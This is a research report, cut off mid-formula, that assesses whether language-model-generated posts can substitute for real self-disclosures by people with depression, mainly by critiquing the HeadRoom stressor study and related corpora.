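# Can text generated by language models replace what people with depression write about themselves in mental-health research?

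## Depression posts as research data, and what replacing them means

Depression is a mental disorder marked by lasting low mood and loss of interest, often with poor sleep, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness and trouble concentrating. According to the World Health Organization, more than 280 million people have it. Many never see a clinician because of cost, stigma or a lack of services (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, *ReDSM5*, 2025). Some of them write about their depression on public forums or in answer to a survey question, and researchers have used that writing as evidence for more than a decade. A person's own account of their feelings, symptoms or troubles is called a self-disclosure.

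Self-disclosures are scarce, private and unevenly spread across social groups. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can imitate one in a few seconds, in whatever voice the researcher asks for. So some researchers now work with generated text (also called synthetic text), which here means text a model writes in the voice of a person with depression. Whether it can replace real self-disclosures depends on what the researcher needs them for and how good they are.

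### What researchers do with self-disclosures

The largest body of work tries to infer from people's posts whether they are at risk of a mental illness, according to *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019). This requires a classifier, a program that learns from a large number of labelled examples to tell writers with the condition from those without it. One training corpus, described in *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), holds the posting histories of 9,921 Reddit users who report a formal diagnosis of depression and 107,316 comparison users.

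Other researchers study stressors, the sources of stress that people name, such as money, work or family. *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics* (2022) draws on 2,607 answers to a survey item that begins "Describe the biggest source of stress in your life at the moment." Respondents also gave demographic details and filled in a validated symptom scale, so researchers can compare stressors between groups and relate them to the severity of symptoms. Researchers can also compare people with different diagnoses. *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) looks for distorted habits of thought in posts by Reddit users who report one or more of nine conditions. The posts date from 2006 to 2017, so they were already nine to twenty years old in the year of the study.

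Ernala and colleagues also list research on why people disclose, what support they get in return, and what norms their communities follow. In that research, the text matters because somebody lived through what it describes, which is not true of generated text, however closely it resembles real posts.

### Two recent human corpora

Bao and colleagues built ReDSM5 from 21,580 Reddit sentences that three clinical experts had already labelled for the symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, a common self-report questionnaire. They rebuilt the full posts and removed duplicates, which left 1,484 posts ranging from 2 to 6,990 words. A licensed psychologist then read every post, marked the sentences that supported or contradicted any of the nine depression symptoms in DSM-5 (the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual), and wrote a short reason for each decision. Depressed mood appeared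 328 times and worthlessness 311 times, but psychomotor changes (visible slowing or agitation) appeared only 35 times. The psychologist found no symptoms in 392 posts.

These labels are careful, but they describe sentences rather than the people who wrote them. A "worthlessness" tag means that the post expresses worthlessness. Nobody interviewed the writers, and one psychologist decided the final tags.

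In *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression* (August 2026), Rutter, Edinger and colleagues first surveyed adults aged 50 and over, recruited through the platform Prolific, and then collected their posts. The survey asked for account names and any past diagnosis of depression, and included the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The researchers scored how positive or negative the wording was in 261,057 posts by 688 Reddit users and 117,801 posts by 210 users of Bluesky, a short-message network. On Bluesky, people with a past diagnosis wrote somewhat more negatively, with a correlation of −0.16 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). On Reddit, the correlation between PHQ-8 score and tone was −0.09, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The PHQ-8 covered only the previous two weeks, while the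 posts could go back years, which may partly explain why the correlation was weak.

Depression datasets differ in what the posts are about. ReDSM5 consists of posts that experts had flagged for symptoms, while Rutter and colleagues collected posts on any topic by people with a history of depression. *MindSET* (2025), built from Reddit posts from 2018 to 2024, excludes mental-health content so that the remaining text is about ordinary things. A model told to write as a depressed person will write about depression. Its output might resemble ReDSM5, but it has no obvious counterpart in the everyday posts of someone with depression.

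### Who is missing, and what nobody checked

Every corpus of this kind starts with people who chose to disclose their condition. Rutter and colleagues could recruit only people willing to reveal both a diagnosis and their accounts, which they list as a bias. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of bipolar disorder, identified 19,685 users who had stated that diagnosis in thirteen years of posts, and describes them as probably a small fraction of the Reddit users who have it.

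Researchers usually identify people with a diagnosis by searching for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression". When annotators in the bipolar study checked 100 of the users, they threw out only three, so the search does find people who report a diagnosis, but it can't confirm that the report is true. *MindSET* treats such statements as correct labels because no clinical record is available to check them against. Ernala and colleagues did have clinical records, for schizophrenia. They trained classifiers on Twitter users who followed a patient organisation's account, on users who reported a diagnosis, and on users whose reports clinicians had judged genuine. These classifiers all scored well on the kind of data they were trained on, but they did poorly on the posts of real patients, and far worse than a classifier trained on patients. The phrase search is the same for depression,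 but because the study concerned a different illness, its result applies to depression only by analogy.

Group comparisons have a further weakness because few users state their demographic details. In the bipolar study, a search for self-reported age or gender matched 14% of users. Researchers therefore often guess these details from the words people use. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) used classifiers that were right about 82% of the time for race and 83% for gender, and kept only the confident guesses. By those guesses, white users and women were over-represented in two well-known Twitter corpora, and the training portion of one contained no Hispanic men. *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics* (Aguirre and Dredze, 2021) ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups words occurring together,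 on the same corpora. In some groups, the topics that set depressed users apart included the boy bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer.

Deletion is harder to measure. Rutter and colleagues, like anyone who gathers posts after the fact, could retrieve only the posts still available when they collected them, so posts that people had already deleted are missing from the data.

A generator that matches one of these corpora matches the writing of people who post, disclose their depression, and leave their posts up, not of everyone who has depression. To match the Twitter corpora perfectly, it would also have to reproduce their content about boy bands. A mismatch needs similar caution, because it can result from flaws in the corpus.

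### Four ways to generate a post

The simplest method is a bare persona prompt, an instruction to write as a described person. *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (Mori, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) built its stressor dataset, HeadRoom, by asking GPT-3 to act like a depressed person of a given race and gender. The model supplies everything in the post beyond those attributes. *SynSym* (2026) adds structure but no human text. The model first breaks each depressive symptom into at least ten narrower ideas and then writes expressions for each, which forces some variety.

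A researcher can also put real posts into the prompt as examples. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025) describes giving Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a user profile and three real Reddit posts, then asking it to write a new post that fits the profile. Some of the real posts came from a mental-health forum.

Rewriting keeps much more of the original post. *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (2025) includes a prompt instructing the model to write three new versions of each real post with the same meaning, emotional tone and risk level. In *PAT* (2026), the model first lists the symptoms a post supports and how severe each one is, then rewrites the post in the style of a given personality type while keeping those symptoms fixed.

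Fine-tuning, the most laborious method, trains a model further on real text to change how it usually writes. In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on real conversations related to depression, then adjusted it to match experts' preferences between outputs.

How the text was generated heavily affects what a study can learn from it. If a researcher counts stressors in rewritten posts, those stressors come from the people who wrote the originals. The rewritten posts also keep the sampling flaws of the originals and perhaps some private details. Text generated from a bare persona prompt reveals no one's private details, which is part of its appeal, but the model produces the stressors in it, and they may not match those that people with depression report.

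### Substitution and augmentation

Substitution replaces all the human text in an analysis with generated text. Augmentation adds generated text to human text, usually to train a classifier. People call both "synthetic data", but their risks are quite different.

Augmentation is the more common of the two in depression detection, and the quantities can be large. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (2025) first trained a depression model on clinical interviews alone, then added generated examples in batches of 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000, and finally merged the largest batches into a million examples. One version of *PAT* produced 48,920 posts, ten for every post in the training set, and left the test set unchanged. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) added generated interview sessions and had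 human checkers look specifically for variety among the depressed speakers, so that the classifier would not learn a single typical patient.

When generated posts are added to a classifier's training data, a test set of only real posts can reveal that the generated ones are bad, because the score falls or fails to rise. When generated posts replace real ones, nothing inside the study can reveal the error. A researcher who counts stressors in a thousand generated posts gets a table whether or not the posts resemble what people write, so the evidence that it describes people has to come from elsewhere. Success at augmentation does not provide that evidence. A classifier needs to learn the boundary between two groups, and exaggerated examples may teach it that perfectly well while giving a false picture of both groups.

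### Algorithmic fidelity

The usual argument for substitution goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They gave the name algorithmic fidelity to the degree to which a model, once told about a group, reproduces the relations between ideas, attitudes and social context found in that group. They set four criteria as a minimum:

1. Readers cannot tell generated answers from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
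2. Readers can infer from an answer the main facts about the person described in the prompt ("backward continuity").
3. The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
4. Across many answers, ideas, demographics and behaviour go together as they do in human data ("pattern correspondence").

They gave no numerical threshold for any of these and asked for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

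Their method, silicon sampling, accounts for the fact that the internet is not a representative sample. A model has its own skewed mix of backgrounds, so the researcher takes the mix from a national survey instead. If *V* is a vote and *B* is a person's background, P(*V*) is the sum over *B* of P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*). The survey supplies P(*B*) and the model supplies P(*V* | *B*), so the quality of the estimate depends on how well the model predicts votes from backgrounds.

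GPT-3 did well on American politics. Evaluators thought people had written 61.7% of the human word lists and 61.2% of the generated ones. The correlation between simulated and reported presidential votes was 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020.

That result may not carry over to depression, for several reasons. The prompts in the voting study included party identification and ideology, which are strong predictors of how an American votes. Among pure independents, for whom party is little help in predicting a vote, the correlation was 0.31 in 2012 and 0.02 in 2020. Argyle and colleagues reasonably reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict. But a prompt that gives only race, gender and a diagnosis has much the same problem, because those facts leave open what is troubling the person. The study's outputs were also much simpler than posts about depression. A vote has two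 values, and the most open-ended text in the study was a list of four words. Silicon sampling also takes its backgrounds from a national election survey, while the corpora of depression posts have the gaps described above. Argyle and colleagues limited their claim to US politics and said that fidelity has to be established for each domain.

Newer models have not done much to strengthen the general case for replacing human respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Claude and two Llama models on survey questions and found that all four overstated how far demographics determine answers. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to roughly 67% in the simulated answers. The larger models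 were no better. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, are more hopeful, but only about particular uses. They tested four models from different companies on a European survey of attitudes to AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individual answers, while the other three sometimes reproduced the spread of answers better. Which model is valid therefore depends on whether the study needs individual answers, distributions or relations between variables.

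### A believable post and a believable collection

Generated posts can easily meet criterion 1, which concerns single texts, and fail criterion 4, which concerns many texts together. Suppose 100 people with depression say what their main stressor is. Thirty name money, 25 work, 20 family and 10 their health. The other 15 each name something that nobody else names, such as a custody hearing, a flooded flat or a brother who stopped calling. A model then answers the same question 100 times and produces 60 posts about money and 40 about work. A clinician would find any one of these posts believable, because money and work are common worries. But a researcher who counted them would report that family is never the main stressor, and would miss the 15 unusual answers, which may be the most useful ones to learn about.

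Reading posts one by one cannot show whether a generated dataset has the right mix of posts. In the k-anonymity study, annotators identified the generated posts with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. That is good evidence that the individual posts were realistic, but it doesn't measure the mix. *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (2025) found that posts from Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o kept the topics, emojis and hashtags of the originals, but all three models produced too many positive posts and too few neutral ones.

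The generation method also affects how closely the mix of generated text matches the human mix. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3 8B write replies to political posts on X. They scored how similarly human and generated replies were distributed across clusters of similar meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Prompting the model with three of a user's past replies gave scores of 0.90 in English and 0.80 in German. Fine-tuning raised these to 0.96 and 0.97.

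Generated answers must also combine into plausible people, even when the overall proportions are right. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each respondent's 100 survey answers as a point and measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest generated one. They divided the 95th percentile of those distances by the same figure for distances between real respondents. A score near 1 means the generated sample covers people as well as a second human sample would. On a US values survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the human proportions, without a language model, scored better, at 1.16. Llama 3.3 70B showed what Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction: its generated respondents were close to some real people, but other real people had no close match. Correcting the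 generated answers so that every question had the right proportions improved Llama's score from 1.28 to 1.15, still short of the 1.04 achieved by a simple statistical model that also accounts for which answers go together. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, narrowed the gap in some settings but never beat that statistical model. A set of generated depression posts could fail in the same way, mentioning money trouble, insomnia and loneliness in the right proportions overall but including nobody who resembles the woman with the custody hearing.

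## Do generated stressor topics match those people report?

Mori and colleagues ran an early test with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model whose training data ended in June 2021. They compared the stressors in HeadRoom with those people had named in a survey, and concluded that GPT-3 has some degree of algorithmic fidelity for the most common ones. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the two collections share several broad themes, such as money and work. The study can't show whether those themes are equally common in both, and some of the differences it found may have little to do with the model.

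### Building HeadRoom

Mori and colleagues paraphrased the survey's question about the biggest source of stress in a person's life. In one version of the prompt, they told GPT-3 to write a blog post about that source of stress. In two others, they set the scene as a post on Reddit's r/Depression forum or a session with a therapist, because GPT-3 gave more detailed answers when it had a setting. The prompts covered eight groups, combining four races (Asian, African American, Hispanic and white) with two genders. Some prompts also named the year 2020 or 2021, and those without a year represented the time before the COVID-19 pandemic.

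This produced 3,120 texts, 780 for each race. The sample text in the paper is general and a few lines long. Its imagined writer feels inadequate, is "struggling to make ends meet", and worries about money and the family's safety.

To find the stressors, Mori and colleagues fitted a structural topic model, which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The model assumes that each word was produced by drawing a topic from the text's mixture and then a word from that topic's list. The software estimates the mixtures and lists that best explain the words in the texts. The model ignores word order and lets the mixtures vary with facts about the writer, here race, gender and period. The researcher must choose the number of topics in advance.

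Mori and colleagues chose 25 topics, following the earlier analysis of the human answers. Two annotators named the topics from their leading keywords and discarded the unclear ones, which left 23. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, which usually counts as moderate (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Mori and colleagues then grouped the 23 topics by hand into eleven broader ones.

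### Who answered the survey

The human data in the comparison, UMD-ODH, are survey answers, not social-media posts. Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik describe the dataset's make-up in *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics*. Women gave 71.1% of the 2,607 answers. White respondents gave 67.5%, Hispanic or Latinx respondents 10.6%, Asian American respondents 9.4% and African American respondents 8.5%. About two thirds of the answers date from the pandemic. Some people answered more than once, so there are fewer respondents than answers.

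Mori and colleagues describe the respondents as patients with clinical diagnoses of depression and psychosis. Yet 38.8% of the answers came with a symptom score too low to count as even minor depression. Both descriptions could be true, since a person can have a diagnosis and few current symptoms, but GPT-3 had instructions to write as somebody who is feeling depressed. The comparison therefore sets a wholly depressed imaginary group against a partly depressed real one. (The demographic table in the HeadRoom paper also swaps the men and women of UMD-ODH, so a reader who relied on it would think that most of the answers came from men.)

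The survey question also asked "What things have you done to deal with it?", which explains why words such as "yoga" and "therapist" turn up in the human answers. The blog-post prompt asked only about the source of stress. A topic model can't separate stressors from remedies, so some of the difference in vocabulary comes from the questions.

### Eight matches and four extras out of eleven

Seven of the eleven broad topics in the generated collection have a counterpart in the human answers. Mori and colleagues report eight matches and four topics that appear only in the generated collection, but they count one generated topic, "finances and unemployment", twice because it matches both a finance topic and an unemployment topic in the human answers.

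The count also depends on how the annotators grouped the topics. Of the 23 finer topics, 14 belong to the four unmatched groups: eight to general stress, three to racism and police violence, two to immigration and one to the pandemic. In the human-written text, the topics about graduate school and daily stress had no match.

For each matched pair of topics, Mori and colleagues measured how similar the keywords were. They looked up each keyword in GloVe, a published dictionary that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers (a vector), so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. They averaged the vectors within each topic and took the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Two sets of random words scored 0.75, so the useful range is roughly 0.75 to 1. The last column below, added for this report, rescales each score *s*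 as (*s* − 0.75) / 0.25, so that 0 is the random baseline and 1 is a perfect match.

| Topic | Human keywords | Generated keywords | Similarity | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | money, bills, pay, sleep, lack | job, struggl, find, make, end | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Relationship | day, stressed, relationship, tried, think | feel, thing, make, depress, like | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Work | work, lot, hard, week, balance | job, stress, work, sourc, life | 0.90 | 0.60 |
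| School | problems, friends, program, plans, dissertation | asian, succeed, expect, pressur, fall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Unemployment | job, new, finding, lost, looking | look, lost, time, get, month | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Health | like, feel, surgery, found, productive | constant, feel, take, health, mental | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Social media and news | help, people, social, use, avoid | like, climat, current, stress, polit | 0.84 | 0.36 |
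| Family | family, focus, year, planning, friends | can, stress, deal, lot, person | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The similarity score of 0.78 for family is only an eighth of the way from the score for random words to that for a perfect match. None of the keywords shown for the generated family topic relates to family.

### Why averaged word vectors are a weak test

The keywords for relationships show the problem more clearly than those for family. Their score is 0.92, the second highest in the table, yet the generated keywords are "feel", "thing", "make", "depress" and "like", none of which refers to a partner, a marriage or a break-up. The human list includes equally ordinary words, such as "day", "tried" and "think". Ordinary words have similar vectors because people use them in many contexts.

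Averaging makes this worse. Suppose each word vector is the sum of a part *c*, common to all words, and an individual part that varies independently from word to word and has average squared length *v*. Averaging *n* random words keeps the common part, while the individual parts largely cancel out. The expected similarity between two such averages is then roughly |*c*|² / (|*c*|² + *v*/*n*), which gets closer to 1 as the lists get longer. If random lists of five words score 0.75, random lists of 30 words from the same vocabulary would score about 0.95. A fair baseline therefore needs random lists as long as the keyword lists. The length is unclear here because the table shows about five keywords per topic, while Mori and colleagues had obtained 30 for each human topic.

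Mori and colleagues report similarity scores only for the pairs of human and generated topics they had already judged to match. Scores for mismatched pairs would show whether the matched pairs are any closer. If the keywords for the human family topic are as close to the generated work topic as to the generated family topic, the score for the two family topics is not evidence that they match.

Keyword lists are also less stable than they appear. Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, studied 14,238 answers from American childcare providers to a similar question about the biggest challenges and concerns for them and their families. They fitted a structural topic model with 30 topics before and after correcting spelling mistakes. No topic kept more than two of its top five words, and four kept none. They also tried BERTopic, a newer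 method that converts each text into a vector and groups texts with similar vectors. No topic from one method shared more than two of its top five words with any topic from the other.

If two analyses of the same human answers differ that much, a difference between human and generated keywords is weak evidence about the model. Jiang and colleagues did find the same broad themes with both methods, including money, housing, health and family. But broad themes are easy to find in almost any text about stress, and someone who had never met a person with depression could guess that money, work and family would come up. Finding such themes in HeadRoom therefore isn't strong evidence that its topics match those people report.

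Fitting one model to both collections together would be better. Every topic would then have the same definition on both sides, and a researcher could compare the shares of human and generated texts that are about money. Comparing random halves of the human answers would show how much disagreement to expect from chance. Mori and colleagues could do neither because they had only the keywords from the human study, not the answers.

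### Where the extra topics came from

The four topics that appeared only in the generated texts were racism and police violence, immigration, the pandemic, and general stress. Each has a plausible source in the prompts. A model is more likely to write about race when the prompt names one, about the pandemic when the prompt is dated 2020, and about helplessness and loneliness when the prompt asks for a depressed writer. The first keyword of the generated school topic is "asian", a word taken from the prompt. Survey respondents also gave their race, but the question about stress didn't mention it.

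The demographic mix of each collection also affects which topics appear. Three quarters of the HeadRoom texts have a non-white narrator, compared with about a third of the survey answers. If one in ten Black writers named racism in both collections, it would appear in 22 of the 2,607 survey answers (0.8%) and 78 of the 3,120 generated texts (2.5%). With 25 topics, the average topic covers 4% of the text, so racism would be much more likely to get its own topic in the generated texts. An extra topic could therefore appear even if the model were perfectly accurate about every group. Reweighting the generated texts to the survey's demographics would remove this problem, much as silicon sampling takes its backgrounds from a national survey.

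A subject can also be missing from the list of human topics even though people wrote about it. Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik list the words that best separate one group's answers from another's, and "covid", "coronavirus" and "pandemic" are among them. People clearly wrote about the pandemic, but the topic model spread those words across other topics. Similarly, in one of Jiang and colleagues' structural topic models, "covid" shared a topic with "financial" and "government", while BERTopic gave the virus its own topic.

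General stress is the most doubtful of the four. The human answers had a topic called daily stress, but Mori and colleagues decided that its keywords were too different to count as a match. They counted the family topics as a match, even though those have no printed keyword in common.

The generated topics of racism and immigration are harder to explain away, because the human topics contain nothing similar. Mori and colleagues cite research linking hostile police encounters with depressed mood and anxiety among African American and Hispanic people, so the generated theme has some basis in fact. But that research doesn't show that people would name the police as their main source of stress. Someone who has experienced racism for years might still name rent as their biggest stressor at the moment.

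### What GPT-3 left out

Mori and colleagues found no mention of suicide or self-harm in the generated texts for any group. People with depression do write about both. The word "suicidal" appears in the vocabulary that Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik drew from the survey, and they kept only words that occurred in at least five surveys.

Suicide is probably missing from the generated texts because of a restriction on the model, as Mori and colleagues themselves suggest. They gave up on ChatGPT because its content filters would have required heavily engineered prompts. The omission is more serious than the extra topics, because researchers can notice and question an extra topic but can't tell from the generated data alone that one is missing. Someone who used HeadRoom to estimate how often people with depression mention suicide would get an estimate of zero that appeared to be supported by 3,120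 texts.

Mori and colleagues do not recommend replacing human data with HeadRoom, nor do they believe it "should be used for supplementing current human data because it can enforce biases". They offer it as a way to study the biases of language models. Their warning is stricter than the paper's conclusion about algorithmic fidelity might suggest.

### Racism as a gap in the human data

Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025), in *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, treat much the same extra topics as an improvement. They wanted to train a classifier to detect suicidal thoughts but suspected that Reddit posts leave out some of the known reasons for such thoughts. They first ran BERTopic on three Reddit datasets to see which topics emerged without guidance. They then reviewed the psychology literature, narrowing 1,042 articles to 51 studies, and identified 23 risk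 factors, including racism, immigration, bereavement, bullying and chronic illness.

They then searched the same three datasets for these factors. The first had 490 posts, the second had data on 500 users from 2005 to 2016, and the third had 2,050 posts from 2021. They used a guided version of BERTopic, in which the researcher supplies a few seed words for each topic. Racism appeared in 36 of the 2021 posts and in neither of the other datasets. Seven factors appeared in none of the three: schizophrenia, stigma against sexual minorities, the death of loved ones, anger, perfectionism, immigration and dementia.

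It is very unlikely that none of 2,050 posts on a suicide forum concerned a death or expressed anger. These zeros may result from the choice of seed words. The seeds for bereavement were "loss", "grief" and "mourn", while "mom" and "dad" were seeds for family problems, so a post about a mother's death could easily be counted under family. The seeds for immigration were "moving", "loneliness" and "culture", and somebody afraid of deportation might use none of them. The study shows that the method rarely found these subjects, but a researcher would have to read a sample of posts to tell whether people rarely wrote about them.

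To fill the gaps, Ghanadian and colleagues extended a generated dataset from their earlier work by prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo to write suicidal and non-suicidal posts about the missing factors. Two expert annotators agreed with 90% of the model's labels. The final dataset had 908 posts, including 39 about racism, 20 about immigration and 39 about dementia. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about suicide when prompted to, which suggests that the absence of suicide from HeadRoom depended on the particular model and prompt used.

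These numbers don't measure how common each factor is, because the researchers chose the topics. They then used guided BERTopic to confirm that the posts contained those topics, which shows only that the model followed instructions. The topics are spread far more evenly than in real posts. Depression accounts for 7% of the generated set, compared with 39% of the 2021 Reddit posts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection*, some prompts for the stress data also specified the topic, covering 43 stressful events from the Holmes and Rahe scale, such as divorce and the death of a spouse, so the resulting text can't be evidence of what people find stressful.

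### Did the added topics help?

Ghanadian and colleagues trained the same small language model, ALBERT, on three sets of posts and tested each version on real and generated posts. The mixed training set had 1,055 posts, including the 908 generated ones, which implies 147 real posts, or 30% of the 490 in the first Reddit dataset.

| Training data | F1, real test posts | Accuracy, real | F1, generated test posts | Accuracy, generated |
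|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Generated only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Mixed | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Training on the mixed set gave the best F1 score on real posts, 0.91 against 0.87 for training on real posts alone. But accuracy rose only from 0.87 to 0.88. The real test set was a fifth of 490 posts, or about 98, so the difference in accuracy is about one post. F1 can rise without accuracy because its formula leaves out non-suicidal posts that are classified correctly. This pattern would appear if the classifier flagged more posts as suicidal, catching more real cases but also raising more false alarms. That may be a good trade in suicide prevention, but the gain is smaller than the F1 scores suggest.

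The larger gain, from 0.70 to 0.90, is on generated test posts. A classifier trained partly on generated text will do better on generated text, whatever topics it covers.

Neither result shows that the added topics worked. The guided search found no posts about racism or immigration in the Reddit dataset behind the real test set, so that test can't show whether the classifier got better at recognising suicidal people who write about either. The only test posts designed to cover such subjects came from a language model. To support the claim that generated posts make detection fairer, researchers would need to collect real posts about these subjects, even just a hundred, and use them only for testing.

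### When an extra topic is an invention

HeadRoom describes racism and immigration as additions, while the suicide study describes them as filled gaps. Both descriptions can be right because the two projects use the text for different purposes. A classifier needs training examples of every topic it may have to classify, including rare ones, and it does little harm if 4% of the training posts concern racism when the true figure is 1%. In a study of what troubles people, the same difference would make the result wrong by a factor of four.

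Showing that a topic is real takes different evidence from showing that it is common. A researcher can show that a topic is real by finding some people who report it, for example by searching the human answers or asking about it in interviews. Measuring how common it is requires a human sample with a known make-up. The risk factors that Ghanadian and colleagues took from the literature are clearly real, but neither they nor Mori and colleagues tried to show that their topics were common.

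In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models replying to people in distress attribute an individual's problems to hardships associated with their group. They took real posts that mentioned no race, religion, sexuality, disability or immigration status, and added only one sentence at the start, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant". They compared nine marginalised identities, four majority ones, two neutral disclosures (student and teacher) and the original post on six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several of the models more often attributed the writer's distress to identity-related hardship when the identity was marginalised, although nothing in the post supported this.

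Goel and colleagues accept that discrimination harms mental health across a population, but object that this doesn't explain why a particular writer is unhappy. They studied replies, so their result applies to generated posts only by analogy, though the analogy is close. A HeadRoom prompt supplies a race, a gender and a mood, and the model has to generate a reason for the mood. If it uses race as that reason, each post will be believable, but far too many posts will attribute the mood to race.

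How often a topic appears is therefore more informative than whether it appears. Mentions of racism would fill a gap in the survey data if generated Black narrators brought it up about as often as Black respondents do when asked directly. If they mentioned it several times as often, it would be a stereotype, even if each post described something that happens to people. HeadRoom could support this comparison if researchers had human answers to compare it with, and a second version generated without race in the prompt would help.

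### A match may be recall

Generated topics may match human ones because the model is reproducing text it was trained on. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of public text, which may include the same posts, such as those on r/Depression, that a researcher later uses as the human standard. A match with those posts is little evidence that the model could describe people whose writing was not in its training data, and those are the people for whom generated text would be most useful.

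A model can learn from a forum's posts how often people there mention money, even if it never repeats a sentence from them. This does no harm when researchers use the generated text to describe that forum in the years the posts were written, and may even be an advantage. It becomes a problem when a researcher takes the match as a sign that the model understands depression in general, and applies the model to another country, an older population or a later year.

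HeadRoom is less vulnerable than most comparisons to the possibility that the model was trained on the human text. One of its three settings was r/Depression, but the human answers came from a research survey rather than a public forum, and the paper that lists their topics appeared in November 2022, more than a year after GPT-3's training data ended. That data certainly included a great deal about stress, but probably not these answers. In the suicide study, by contrast, all three human datasets came from Reddit, with posts from 2021 or earlier.

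The clearest test would use human answers written after the model's training ended. The childcare survey that Jiang and colleagues analysed would suit this well, because providers answered the same question from March 2021 to October 2025. A model whose training ended partway through could generate answers for the whole period. If its topics matched the human ones before that date and diverged afterwards, the earlier match was probably due to recall of training data.

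### Comparisons with newer models

Text-davinci-003 is several generations old, and a current model might do much better. Later comparisons cover only parts of the question. *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (2025) compared real posts about elections and by influencers with versions generated by Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. The generated posts all contained considerably fewer unique topics than the real ones. Researchers studying stressors should worry most about this loss of rare answers, although the posts had nothing to do with mental health.

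*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) is closer in subject, since it compares real Reddit posts with generated self-descriptions of people with disabilities. The generated text came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and a Mixtral model, and "grateful" and "proud" were among the words most typical of it.

*LLM-Based Synthetic Dataset for Mental Health Text Analysis* (2026) uses several contemporary models to rewrite 5,184 real posts from forums on depression, anxiety and mental health. Because the models started from existing posts, the dataset is useful for comparing style but can't show which stressors a model would choose by itself.

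None of these studies compares a 2026 model's responses to the HeadRoom prompts with human answers. This comparison would be inexpensive, but suitable human answers have become harder to find. UMD-ODH is useful because people wrote its answers before ChatGPT existed, but a 2026 model's training data may include the published lists of its topics. The training data may also include HeadRoom, which Mori and colleagues released publicly.

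Collecting new answers would avoid that problem but create another, because some survey respondents now use language models to write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and looked for signs of model use, mainly in what respondents copied and pasted. They estimated that fewer than 10% of respondents recruited through Prolific used a model, compared with more than 80% of those recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, but they could not confirm who had. The suspect answers were longer and more detailed. A researcher who recruited on the wrong platform could unknowingly compare generated text with generated text and find a close match. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, and a new stressor survey would need a similar check before anyone could treat its answers as human.

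## How generated text portrays demographic groups

HeadRoom contains the same number of texts for each race, so Mori and colleagues could compare the stressors that GPT-3 gave to different groups. African American narrators write more about health and police violence, Asian narrators about work and school, Hispanic narrators about family and immigration, and men about money. Some of these contrasts match findings from human writing, and others contradict them. Even a contrast that matches can reflect a stereotype, because a model can greatly exaggerate a small real difference.

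### Measuring differences in word use

Mori and colleagues compared the groups' topics and also counted words with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that sorts about 6,400 word stems into categories such as work, family and health. A stem can belong to several categories, so "father" counts as male, family and social.

For each category, they calculated a log-odds ratio with a prior. Suppose group A's texts contain *y* words from a category out of *n* words in total, and a separate background corpus contains *a* such words out of *b*. After adding the background counts, the odds of the category in group A are

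(*y* + *a*) / (*n* + *b* − *y* − *a*)

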